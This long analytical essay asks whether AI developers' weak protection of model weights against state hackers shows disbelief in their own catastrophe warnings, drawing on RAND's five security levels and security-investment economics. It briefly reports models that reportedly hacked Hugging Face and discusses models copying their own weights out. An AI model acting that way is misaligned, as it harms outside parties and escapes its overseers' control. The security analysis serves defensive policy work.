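# Model weight security as a test of whether AI developers believe their models are dangerous

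## Model weights, state attackers and what company leaders say about catastrophe

Model weight security is the protection of trained AI models against unauthorized copying. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode what it can do. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent copying, but leaders of several frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) have also warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics question their sincerity, arguing that people who believed this would protect the weights far better, especially against state attackers. These are intelligence services, or groups working for a government, with resources that criminals lack.

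New reporting relevant to the dispute appeared on December 4, 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a Financial Times story that security reviews had found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, able to keep out criminal gangs but highly vulnerable to government hackers.

### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

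A model starts as an architecture, a plan for how a very large set of numbers will combine to turn an input into an output. The numbers are useless until training repeatedly adjusts them, using huge amounts of data, to produce good outputs. The finished numbers are the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organization that studied how to secure weights, describes them as combining everything expensive that goes into a model: computing power, data and the methods that made training efficient. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The weights are stored in a file terabytes in size, which anyone with the right access can copy.

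Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to RAND, the thief then needs only two more things to have a working model. The first is computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), so a million words would have cost less than seven dollars. Current models write much more while they work through a task, which raises the cost, but it is still far below the cost of training. The second is knowledge of the architecture, a small amount of information that many researchers and engineers need for their jobs. One of them could memorize it and leave, or the thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

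Neither requirement would delay a government for long. Computing power limits how much a thief can do, since a model of this size won't run on a laptop and running thousands of copies at once takes a data center. A major state can supply one, and a lone hacker, who usually can't, could sell the file to somebody who can.

The size of the file helps the defender a little, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice or block than a short document. But, as RAND also points out, customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the developer cannot keep the weights offline.

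Nobody can recall stolen model weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same is true of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the files they host, which deters casual users, but a determined person will have saved a copy or will find one elsewhere. The developer also cannot push a fix to copies it does not control. These limits apply equally to stolen weights, and because copying leaves the original in place, the developer may never learn of the theft.

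RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, so they evidently put those leaks in a different category. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that states haven't stolen weights, because an intelligence service that had succeeded would have every reason to keep it secret.

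A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, it trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) warned that AI companies based in China were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The imitation is worth less than the original, but securing the weights would not prevent distillation, because it requires only the outputs, which the original developer sells.

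### Three dangers

"Catastrophe" covers at least three different fears in this debate, and stolen weights matter much more to some of them than to others.

Misuse is the most direct risk of weight theft. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run filters and monitors on their own servers. A stolen copy runs without those filters and monitors. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many safeguards reside in the weights themselves, so the copy does keep its trained refusals. But Bengio and colleagues describe how people with access to a model's weights can undo its safety training by training it further on harmful examples. They add that a thief would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push a company to deploy its models safely.

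How much the theft of model weights matters depends on how dangerous the model is without its safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The case for releasing such a model depends on those safeguards, but a thief doesn't have to keep them. If a government steals the model, its copy can leak again, so someone else could misuse it.

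A rival state might also steal a model to close the gap with the country that built it. *AI Security Priorities* puts the possible loss at years of technological lead and predicts that theft would worsen the race between countries. Years looks like a high estimate. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than one year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, and if a nearly equivalent model will be free to download within a year, theft puts the thief only months ahead of that release. Stolen weights are also only a partial guide to building the next model, because they contain the results of a company's algorithmic secrets (its unpublished methods for training and running models more efficiently) but don't spell out the methods. Still, a few months could matter a lot if AI is by then speeding up military work or its own development, and a thief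 who got in once may get in again.

Another danger is loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. This can happen without any theft. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026). Theft could indirectly make such events more likely. A developer that fears losing its lead has less patience for slow safety work, and a foreign operator may watch a stolen copy less closely. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists damage to alignment efforts (the work of getting models to pursue the goals people intend) among the harms of poor security. Security also has a more direct bearing on loss of control, because barriers that stop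 an intruder from copying the weights out would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sorts the dangers in much the same way. Gizmodo reports that his list includes "autonomy risks," "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power." What weak security can show depends on which of these a leader fears most. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of a model in their own data center could sincerely regard weight theft as a side issue. That defense is much harder to make for someone who warns about bioweapons or authoritarian states getting ahead.

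### Why anyone looks at conduct

Leaders of AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In January 2026 Amodei published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that AI would "test who we are as a species" (Fortune, 2026). Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks call for stronger safeguards as a developer's models gain more dangerous abilities, and in several of them those safeguards include security for the weights.

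None of this settles what the leaders believe, because a warning is easy to issue and may benefit the company. It can signal to investors and customers that the product is powerful. It also gets the company a hearing with the legislators who might regulate it, perhaps on terms that suit it better than its competitors. Quartz allowed that Amodei's essay might be sincere but called its timing "marketing-grade," since Claude received a product update on the same day, and read the essay as a pitch for Anthropic as the one company worrying publicly. The timing is weak evidence, because a company that ships updates constantly will usually have one close to any essay it publishes. But the broader suspicion doesn't depend on the timing, since a leader could publish the same essay without believing the warnings, merely because they were useful.

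Political scientists' standard answer to this sort of problem is to look for costly signals. *Decoding Intentions*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea to AI. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will lose money, reputation or political standing if they back down or fail to make good on it. The study distinguishes four mechanisms. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a safety framework. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by building a hardened data center. It can take on installment costs, which fall due later, such as years of wages for a security team. Or it can take on reducible costs, which are up-front outlays that it may partly earn back. Spending on good security would partly fit this last category if it helped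 to win government contracts.

Bengio and colleagues expect protecting weights against states to take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and while a company could make some of the improvements fairly quickly, others, such as securing its hardware supply chain, would probably take years. The protection also slows research, because researchers work with the weights every day and each restriction on who can access them, or from where, gets in the way. For a company racing competitors, that delay may matter more than the expense.

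Spending on protection against states is harder to explain by commercial caution alone than spending on protection against other thieves. RAND observes that developers have always had a commercial motive to secure their models. A company that thought its products harmless would still pay to keep criminals and competitors away from them, so spending on that protection is weak evidence that a company believes in catastrophe. Commercial companies don't often plan for high-priority operations by governments, but RAND includes them in the interest of the wider public.

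The contrast between easy talk and expensive action is not entirely clear, because being seen as dangerous can do a company considerable harm. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a day later Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the order less than three weeks later, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The models had raised security concerns, and it would be an overstatement to say that Anthropic's own warnings caused the order. But the newsletter essayist twmrg argues in *The Munition in Every Press Release* that improvised legal arguments of the kind used against Anthropic rely on what the target has already said about itself, and that Anthropic had said a lot. If that is right, a company takes some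 risk when it talks about danger.

A company's conduct can be ambiguous too. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at cyberattack, and to give selected technology partners access so that defenders could get a head start. Holding back a product looks costly, and it is better evidence of concern than an essay. A skeptic can answer that calling a model too dangerous to sell is also a memorable way to advertise it.

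Outsiders can also see very little of a developer's security. CSET notes a tension between security and the openness that signaling requires. The tension is sharp for weights, because a company that described its defenses in detail would be helping attackers. CSET also cautions that signals can be noisy, that some are unintentional, and that companies may think about the costs of signals differently from governments. Observers therefore have only partial evidence about conduct with mixed motives, and the question is how much a developer's protection of its weights can reveal about whether its leaders believe what they say about catastrophe.

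## The argument from weak security to disbelief, premise by premise

Written out in full, the critics' case against the leaders' sincerity makes five claims about a company leader.

1. The leader expects the company's model, or one of its near successors, to enable a catastrophe in the wrong hands.
2. The leader expects states to try to steal it.
3. Security measures are available that would make theft less likely, at a cost the company could bear.
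4. The leader cares about the harm and controls the budget.
5. The company has not bought the protection.

If the first four claims were true of a sensible person, that person would have bought the protection, so at least one of the five claims must be false. The critics reject the first and conclude that the leader doesn't believe in the danger. But rejecting any of the other four would also resolve the conflict, so the critics have to show that those four are better supported than the leader's sincerity.

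### Objections to the premises

There is plenty of evidence that leaders expect danger from AI. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026). A month later Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures, the agency reported in *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). The second statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of.

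These warnings are about what AI might do, but the argument needs a belief about what a thief might do with one company's model weights. An open letter of August 2026 comes closer. Its more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that hospitals and companies could soon face AI-enabled cyberattacks, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. But people who warn of a limited window for defense presumably expect attackers to get these abilities soon, one way or another. Someone who expects that can be very frightened of AI and still believe that a theft would bring the danger forward by only a few months.

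Leaders almost certainly expect states to try to steal model weights. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing such hiring. In it, the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider compares the targeting of big technology companies to the targeting of countries. The best objection is that spies have easier options than stealing weights, such as recruiting researchers, collecting algorithmic secrets or leaving the job to companies that distill the models. That doesn't help the leaders much, because an intelligence service can do all of these and go after the weights too.

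Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their systems, named several security measures to the Financial Times: isolating systems from outside networks, controlling the supply chain more tightly and restricting what employees can access (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of models. Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialized expertise, which they cannot simply buy. If nothing on the market would stop a determined state, or if the delay would let a competitor take the lead, the third premise fails in its strong form. A weaker form still holds, because a measure can be worth adopting even if it only makes theft less likely.

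The fourth premise assumes both motive and power, and both are open to doubt. A chief executive answers to directors and investors, who may not approve spending billions on security that mostly benefits people outside the company. A leader who has the power may sincerely think the money would do more good elsewhere. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic presented its share offering as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. On that reasoning, money and a strong market position are safety measures, and a company would have to justify a security program that reduced either.

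A developer could care a great deal about the danger and still think better security has drawbacks. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that an AI race has lower stakes if the loser can steal the winner's weights. Securing the weights raises the stakes, which could push rival states to race harder. The post presents this as a plausible side effect and does not claim that security does more harm than good. Probably few executives have skimped on security for this reason.

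The remaining premise is that the companies have not bought this protection. Reviewers reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels, which is too low to stop states, though Faisal adds Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. A larger difficulty is that this protection takes years to build, and a company halfway through may look much like one that isn't trying. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, recalls that the team had two part-time members in 2022. By late 2026 the company was recruiting from intelligence agencies. Anthropic's commercial value also grew enormously in those years, which would have justified much of the change. A critic can reply that leaders who were signing statements about extinction in 2023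 had time to start earlier.

### Who has argued this way

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a supporter of open-source AI, made the argument on X in March 2024 during a quarrel with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. Khosla had asked him whether he would open-source the Manhattan Project, and Andreessen extended the comparison, as Confino (2024) recounts in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. If AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, and the risk is the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it, then OpenAI ought to have strict vetting and clearances, constant internal surveillance, and hardened buildings with armed guards around the clock. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese." He wrote that China could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, and he assumed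 that it was already downloading all American AI research and code every night.

Andreessen concluded from this that the government must nationalize OpenAI at once, as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*. He meant this as a reductio ad absurdum, to show that anyone who accepts the comparison with the bomb ends up demanding nationalization and so should give up the comparison. In a follow-up he wrote, "Of course every part of this is absurd," and gave as his first reason that "AI isn't nukes, it's math." Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. Khosla agreed that the top AI companies needed better protection, with government help, and still thought that AI mattered more than the bomb.

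Andreessen infers what AI is from how AI companies behave, but their conduct can show at most what their leaders think, and the leaders could be wrong. The Manhattan Project is also an awkward standard. Hetzner mentions that Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, and stole secrets that helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb quickly. Nobody infers from this that the people running the project doubted the bomb would work. A theft, or a high risk of one, is therefore weak evidence of what leaders believe by itself. The effort they put into preventing theft is better evidence, and Andreessen's contrast still has some force there.

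Others have also observed that security is weak but still maintain that AI is dangerous. In *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that AI companies talk of building an immensely powerful weapon but do not treat it as one, and he wanted them to start doing so. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has penetrated all the frontier labs. This is close to what Andreessen assumed, but the paper gives it as a reason for the government to help secure the research.

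Anne Neuberger's remark of December 2026 belongs with these. Neuberger has run intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and served as a US deputy national security adviser. Faisal reports that in the Financial Times story she pointed to a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. Mehta quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more." She doesn't accuse anyone of insincerity in either account. A mandate makes most sense if the danger is real and the companies won't pay to reduce it unless required to.

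*Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026) applies a similar test of belief to people's retirement savings. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not unreasonable." Lee asked in response who was cashing out their retirement savings, and argued that if nobody is, people believe in a better future than they admit. But someone who accepts Hinton's 10% still has a 90% chance of a future without that disaster, and should keep their savings for it. Anyone using such a test has to work out what a belief would require people to do before counting their conduct against it.

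### When protection is worth buying

For weight security, the calculation needs five quantities. Suppose a company can buy a package of measures. Let p0 be the chance of theft without the package and p1 the chance with it. H is the expected harm to others from a theft. C is the full cost of the package, including lost research time. The last quantity, w, is the weight that the leader puts on harm to others, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who minds it as much as a loss of their own. The package is worth buying if

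(p0 − p1) × H × w > C

The company's own loss from a theft would add to the left side, but leaving it out for now makes the effect of the other terms easier to see. The table starts with a leader who buys the package, then varies the assumptions about one factor at a time. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

| Leader | p0 | p1 | H | w | C | Benefit as the leader counts it | Buys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
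| Starting case | 10% | 5% | $1 trillion | 0.1 | $4 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Expects less harm from a theft | 10% | 5% | $100 billion | 0.1 | $4 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Thinks theft less likely | 6% | 3% | $1 trillion | 0.1 | $4 billion | $3 billion | No |
| Thinks the measures work less well | 10% | 8% | $1 trillion | 0.1 | $4 billion | $2 billion | No |
| Cares less about others | 10% | 5% | $1 trillion | 0.05 | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | No |
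| Faces a higher cost | 10% | 5% | $1 trillion | 0.1 | $8 billion | $5 billion | No |

Five of the six leaders decline, but only one of those five doubts the danger. The other four agree that a theft would cause a trillion dollars of harm.

Even H is an imperfect measure of the belief that critics want to test, because it covers only the additional harm that a theft would cause. A leader who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, with or without a theft, has an H close to zero despite believing that AI is very dangerous.

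The critics can fairly answer that the harms in question are far larger than a trillion dollars. If we value eight billion lives at just $1 million each, human extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. If a theft raised the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, H would be $8 trillion. A $4 billion package that cut the risk of theft by five percentage points would then be worth buying for anyone with a w above 0.01. A leader could hardly claim a lower w, since extinction would also kill them and everyone they love. These numbers are illustrations too, but with other numbers it is still true that the more extreme the warning, the less moderate differences in the other terms can excuse inaction. A leader who warns of extinction but won't pay for security needs a more drastic excuse, such as that a theft would add practically nothing to the danger, that the measures would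 barely work, or that they would make the company lose its place in the race.

### The company's loss and everyone's loss

Businesses routinely face a lower-stakes version of this decision. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) is the standard economic treatment. In its model, a firm that spends nothing more on security has an expected loss equal to the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds, times the money the firm would then lose. Spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but each dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

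Gordon and Loeb show that, for two families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. In one of these families, each extra dollar removes the same fraction, k, of the remaining risk. If the expected loss starts at E, then after spending z it is E × e^(−kz). The total of spending and remaining loss is smallest when z = ln(kE)/k. As a share of E, that is ln(kE)/(kE), which peaks at 1/e when kE = e. So more effective security or a larger loss can raise the budget in dollars, but can't push it above 37% of the expected loss. A firm that spends the full 37% also leaves 37% of the original risk in place, because removing more would cost more than it saved.

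To apply this to weights, again with illustrative figures, suppose the chance of theft is 10%. If the company would lose $10 billion, its expected loss is $1 billion and its security budget should not exceed about $370 million. If the loss to everyone would be $1 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion and the ceiling is about $37 billion. A leader could choose either budget while holding the same view of how dangerous the model is, depending on whether they count only the company's loss or everyone's. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on others an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity by private firms.

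The two ceilings are a hundredfold apart, but the best budgets may be much closer. Suppose security works just well enough that the company's best budget is the full $370 million, which cuts the risk of theft from 10% to about 3.7%. With the same measures available, a leader who counted the whole trillion would spend about $2.1 billion, less than six times as much, and cut the risk below 0.04%. A critic therefore can't expect a sincere and public-spirited leader to spend a hundred times what a merely commercial one would. Outsiders might still notice the difference if they could see the budgets.

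Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses, so the trillion-dollar case is outside its intended use. They assume a firm that cares only about the average outcome, not the risk around it, and note that a firm facing an immense loss would be more cautious and spend more. They also assume that new security has no fixed costs. A hardened data center has enormous fixed costs, and if these are high enough, the best choice can be to buy nothing. Companies might then be well defended against criminals but hardly at all against states, with no level of security in between worth paying for.

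The 37% limit isn't universal either. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs cases in which the best budget approaches 50% of the expected loss, or 100% under slightly looser assumptions. In these cases, some finite sum removes almost all the risk, and each dollar removes a growing fraction of the remaining risk as spending approaches that sum. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov and Lelarge with separate proofs that the 37% limit holds when that fraction never grows. Nobody knows which description fits defense against an intelligence service, but the gap between private and social loss doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

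Another of Gordon and Loeb's results bears on Andreessen's assumption that China is already inside. In the family of curves described above, information that is almost certain to leak is so expensive to protect that the best budget is zero. In their numerical example, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing if an attack has less than about a 10% chance of success or more than about a 70% chance. A leader who really thought that spies already had free access might therefore conclude that a moderately larger security budget would be wasted. This defense is uncomfortable because it gets stronger as security gets worse, but it does follow from the model.

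A leader who believes the warnings but budgets only for the private loss leaves everyone else to bear most of the risk. That is indifference, which is arguably a worse charge than disbelief. It also explains why Neuberger's remedy doesn't depend on whether executives expect a catastrophe. A legal requirement can make a company spend as if the whole loss were its own.

### What weak security is worth as evidence

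A leader who sincerely believes the company's models are dangerous might still run a poorly defended company, so weak security can't prove disbelief, but it can make disbelief more likely. How much more likely depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of weak security if the leader doesn't believe the models are dangerous, divided by its probability if the leader does.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a leader believes the warnings. Suppose also that a believer's company would have weak security 80% of the time and a disbeliever's 95% of the time. These figures are illustrative. Of every 200 such leaders, half of them believers, 80 believers and 95 disbelievers would run companies with weak security. An observer who learns that a company's security is weak should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that its leader believes the warnings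 from 50% to 80 out of 175, or about 46%.

Most of the disagreement is about the 80%. Someone who thinks that protection against states is affordable and that these leaders control their budgets will expect believers to have bought it. If only 30% of believers would have weak security, the same observation lowers the observer's estimate from 50% to 24%. The second, third and fourth premises of the argument are in effect reasons for choosing a low number, and every good objection to them is a reason to raise it.

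An observer can apply the ratio once for each company with weak security only if the cases are independent. Five such companies would then lower the observer's estimate from 50% to about 30%. But a shared weakness may well have a shared cause, such as the difficulty of the task or pressure from competitors. Evidence of a shared cause makes weak security more likely among believers, so the estimate should fall by less. A company that lagged far behind equally rich rivals would be clearer evidence of what its own leader believes.

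Strong security would not prove belief in catastrophe either. With the original illustrative figures, 20% of believers and 5% of disbelievers would run well-defended companies, so finding one would raise the observer's confidence that the company believes from 50% to 80%. But 5% may be too low. Disbelievers also have expensive training runs and algorithmic secrets to protect, and perhaps government customers who insist on good security. If 15% of them would protect their weights well, strong security would raise confidence only to about 57%. Even protection against spies can be an ordinary commercial decision if a competitor has a government's help.

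## What it takes to keep weights from a state: RAND's five security levels

A security budget is a poor guide to whether a company could stop a state from stealing its weights, because protection depends on many specific measures and a gap in one can undo the rest. The usual reference for those measures is the RAND report cited earlier, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). It divides attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop each one. Reviewers reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

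### How RAND built the scale

The report rests mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government information security specialists, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The people RAND thanks include Neuberger, who later criticized the companies' spending. With so many company insiders involved, executives could hardly claim they hadn't been told what defending against a state involves. RAND stresses that not every expert backed every recommendation.

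RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. It included a vector if it found evidence of a successful real attack, if several experts testified that such attacks had happened in secret, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely. They fall into nine groups: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main defenses, exploiting features specific to AI, reaching supposedly inaccessible data or networks, getting physical access, compromising suppliers, and working through people. Strong defenses against one group don't make up for weak defenses against another.

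The experts then helped score how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly describes the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defenses. Success means getting a step closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. RAND describes the published scores as the "center of mass" of expert opinion, because some experts answered in words or ranges and most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND disregarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

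RAND used these scores to help assign each defensive measure to a security level. It generally chose the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack the measure counters. It then revised the lists with the experts to account for things the scores leave out, such as the need for several layers of defense.

RAND points out that a score for one operation understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If a defense stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

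### The five levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, then suggests a list of measures, called a benchmark, that would roughly achieve it. The table lists a few of these measures. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1), including many hobbyists and more experienced hackers whose attacks are completely untargeted | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training | No number given |
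| SL2 | Most professional opportunists (OC2), who make a moderate effort or don't pick a specific target | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews | No number given |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3), as well as well-funded terrorists and industrial spies | Restricted software for using the weights, an insider threat program, tests by an elite outside team | Two |
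| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4), including many intelligence agencies | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output, vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence | Eight |

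The first two levels require diligence more than sacrifice. A company gets many of the protections in SL1 by using modern platforms and cloud providers, but RAND considers that level reliable only against the most trivial attackers. SL2 mostly means applying the industry's best practices everywhere. It does not cover insider threats, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

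SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. An employee who wants to copy the weights may already have a badge and a login, so this level restricts what authorized people can do. Fewer people have access to the weights, and those who do work through software that makes the file hard to copy. The most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. Some of these measures also hinder an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. RAND groups disgruntled employees with world-renowned criminal hackers because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment.

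SL4 is meant to stop the routine operations of states, which the most capable countries can run more than 100 times a year. RAND assumes that these attackers know of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered, so at the most critical points the company has to build protection into specialized hardware instead of relying on software and general-purpose hardware. This may change how it sets up its data centers. The security team must also be able to refuse compromises that other departments want, and the company has to put preventing leaks ahead of other goals. For a company in a race, much of the burden of SL4 is therefore slower progress.

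SL5 is meant to defend against the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND says that a system at any lower level "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. Except for production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody gets unsupervised access. If the model breaks down, staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to that network to find the fault, even if customers are waiting.

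The requirement for independent layers shows how steeply the demands rise. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, two layers let through one attempt in four, four layers one in 16, and eight layers one in 256. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. A supplier whose product is in all eight layers could undermine them all, as could an administrator with the power to switch them off, which helps explain why the upper levels are so strict about suppliers and staff.

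Limiting how fast data can leave the hardware slows theft because the weights are a large file. If they fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. But a popular model also sends out a lot of legitimate output, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether a limit could be tight enough to stop a thief without hurting customers.

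### What states can do that others can't

According to the report's main analysis, eight of the 38 attack vectors were likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Nevo and colleagues put the number at about a dozen in their summary. A company could defend itself well against every criminal group without preparing for these attacks.

States also work on a scale that few companies plan for. RAND cites reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an FBI director's statement implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A state can reuse its tools, so its next operation may cost far less than developing them did. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Attackers have breached US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft despite heavy spending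 on security, so a breach doesn't prove that an organization neglected security.

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible." Off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and a commercial model has to be online. Nevo and colleagues thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and put in place. If no company could reach SL5 in 2024, every company would have lacked it, whether or not it believed its models were dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the absence of SL5 that year is not evidence of what any company believed.

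Nevo and colleagues called eight measures urgent, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and running insider threat programs. Frontier developers had not yet comprehensively implemented these measures, though most were feasible within about a year if a company made them a priority. A company that still hadn't implemented them by late 2026 could not easily blame the state of technology.

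The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about what would achieve SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to keep out every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests easing that conflict by giving researchers more restricted tools, so that many can work with a model without being able to copy it.

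Either extreme view would give a company a reason not to pursue SL5. If the SL3 measures suffice, the company needs nothing more, and if nothing stops a top state, the extra spending is wasted. So a leader who is terrified of AI could still follow a qualified expert's advice and decline to pursue SL5. But the pessimistic view is a weaker reason to skip SL4, because that level is meant to stop more ordinary state operations.

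### The long lead time for buildings and hardware

In 2026 a group working to make SL5 achievable published the first revision of a standard for AI data centers. It concentrates on requirements that companies must plan for years ahead, such as building facilities, buying hardware and developing skills. Unlike software, a data center and its hardware are hard to change once thousands of chips are running there. The group aims to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, roughly the date implied by RAND's five years, and concluded that this required starting immediately. It also identified requirements that the private sector may not be able to meet without government help.

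Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. RAND had already judged that companies would probably need help from the national security community to implement all the SL5 measures.

Because SL5 has a long lead time, a developer can't wait to start on it until it has a model that needs it. If a leader expects to have such a model in 2029, the company has to make decisions about buildings and hardware well before then. Those decisions could reveal more about what the leader sincerely expects than the company's current security level does. But outsiders may struggle to learn about them, since a company has good reason to keep the design of a secure building secret.

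### Secrets that fit into a conversation

Algorithmic secrets need different protection from weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's method to them, identifying 44 attack vectors and defining five parallel security levels. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief who stole such methods, rather than the weights of one model, could train every later model for less money.

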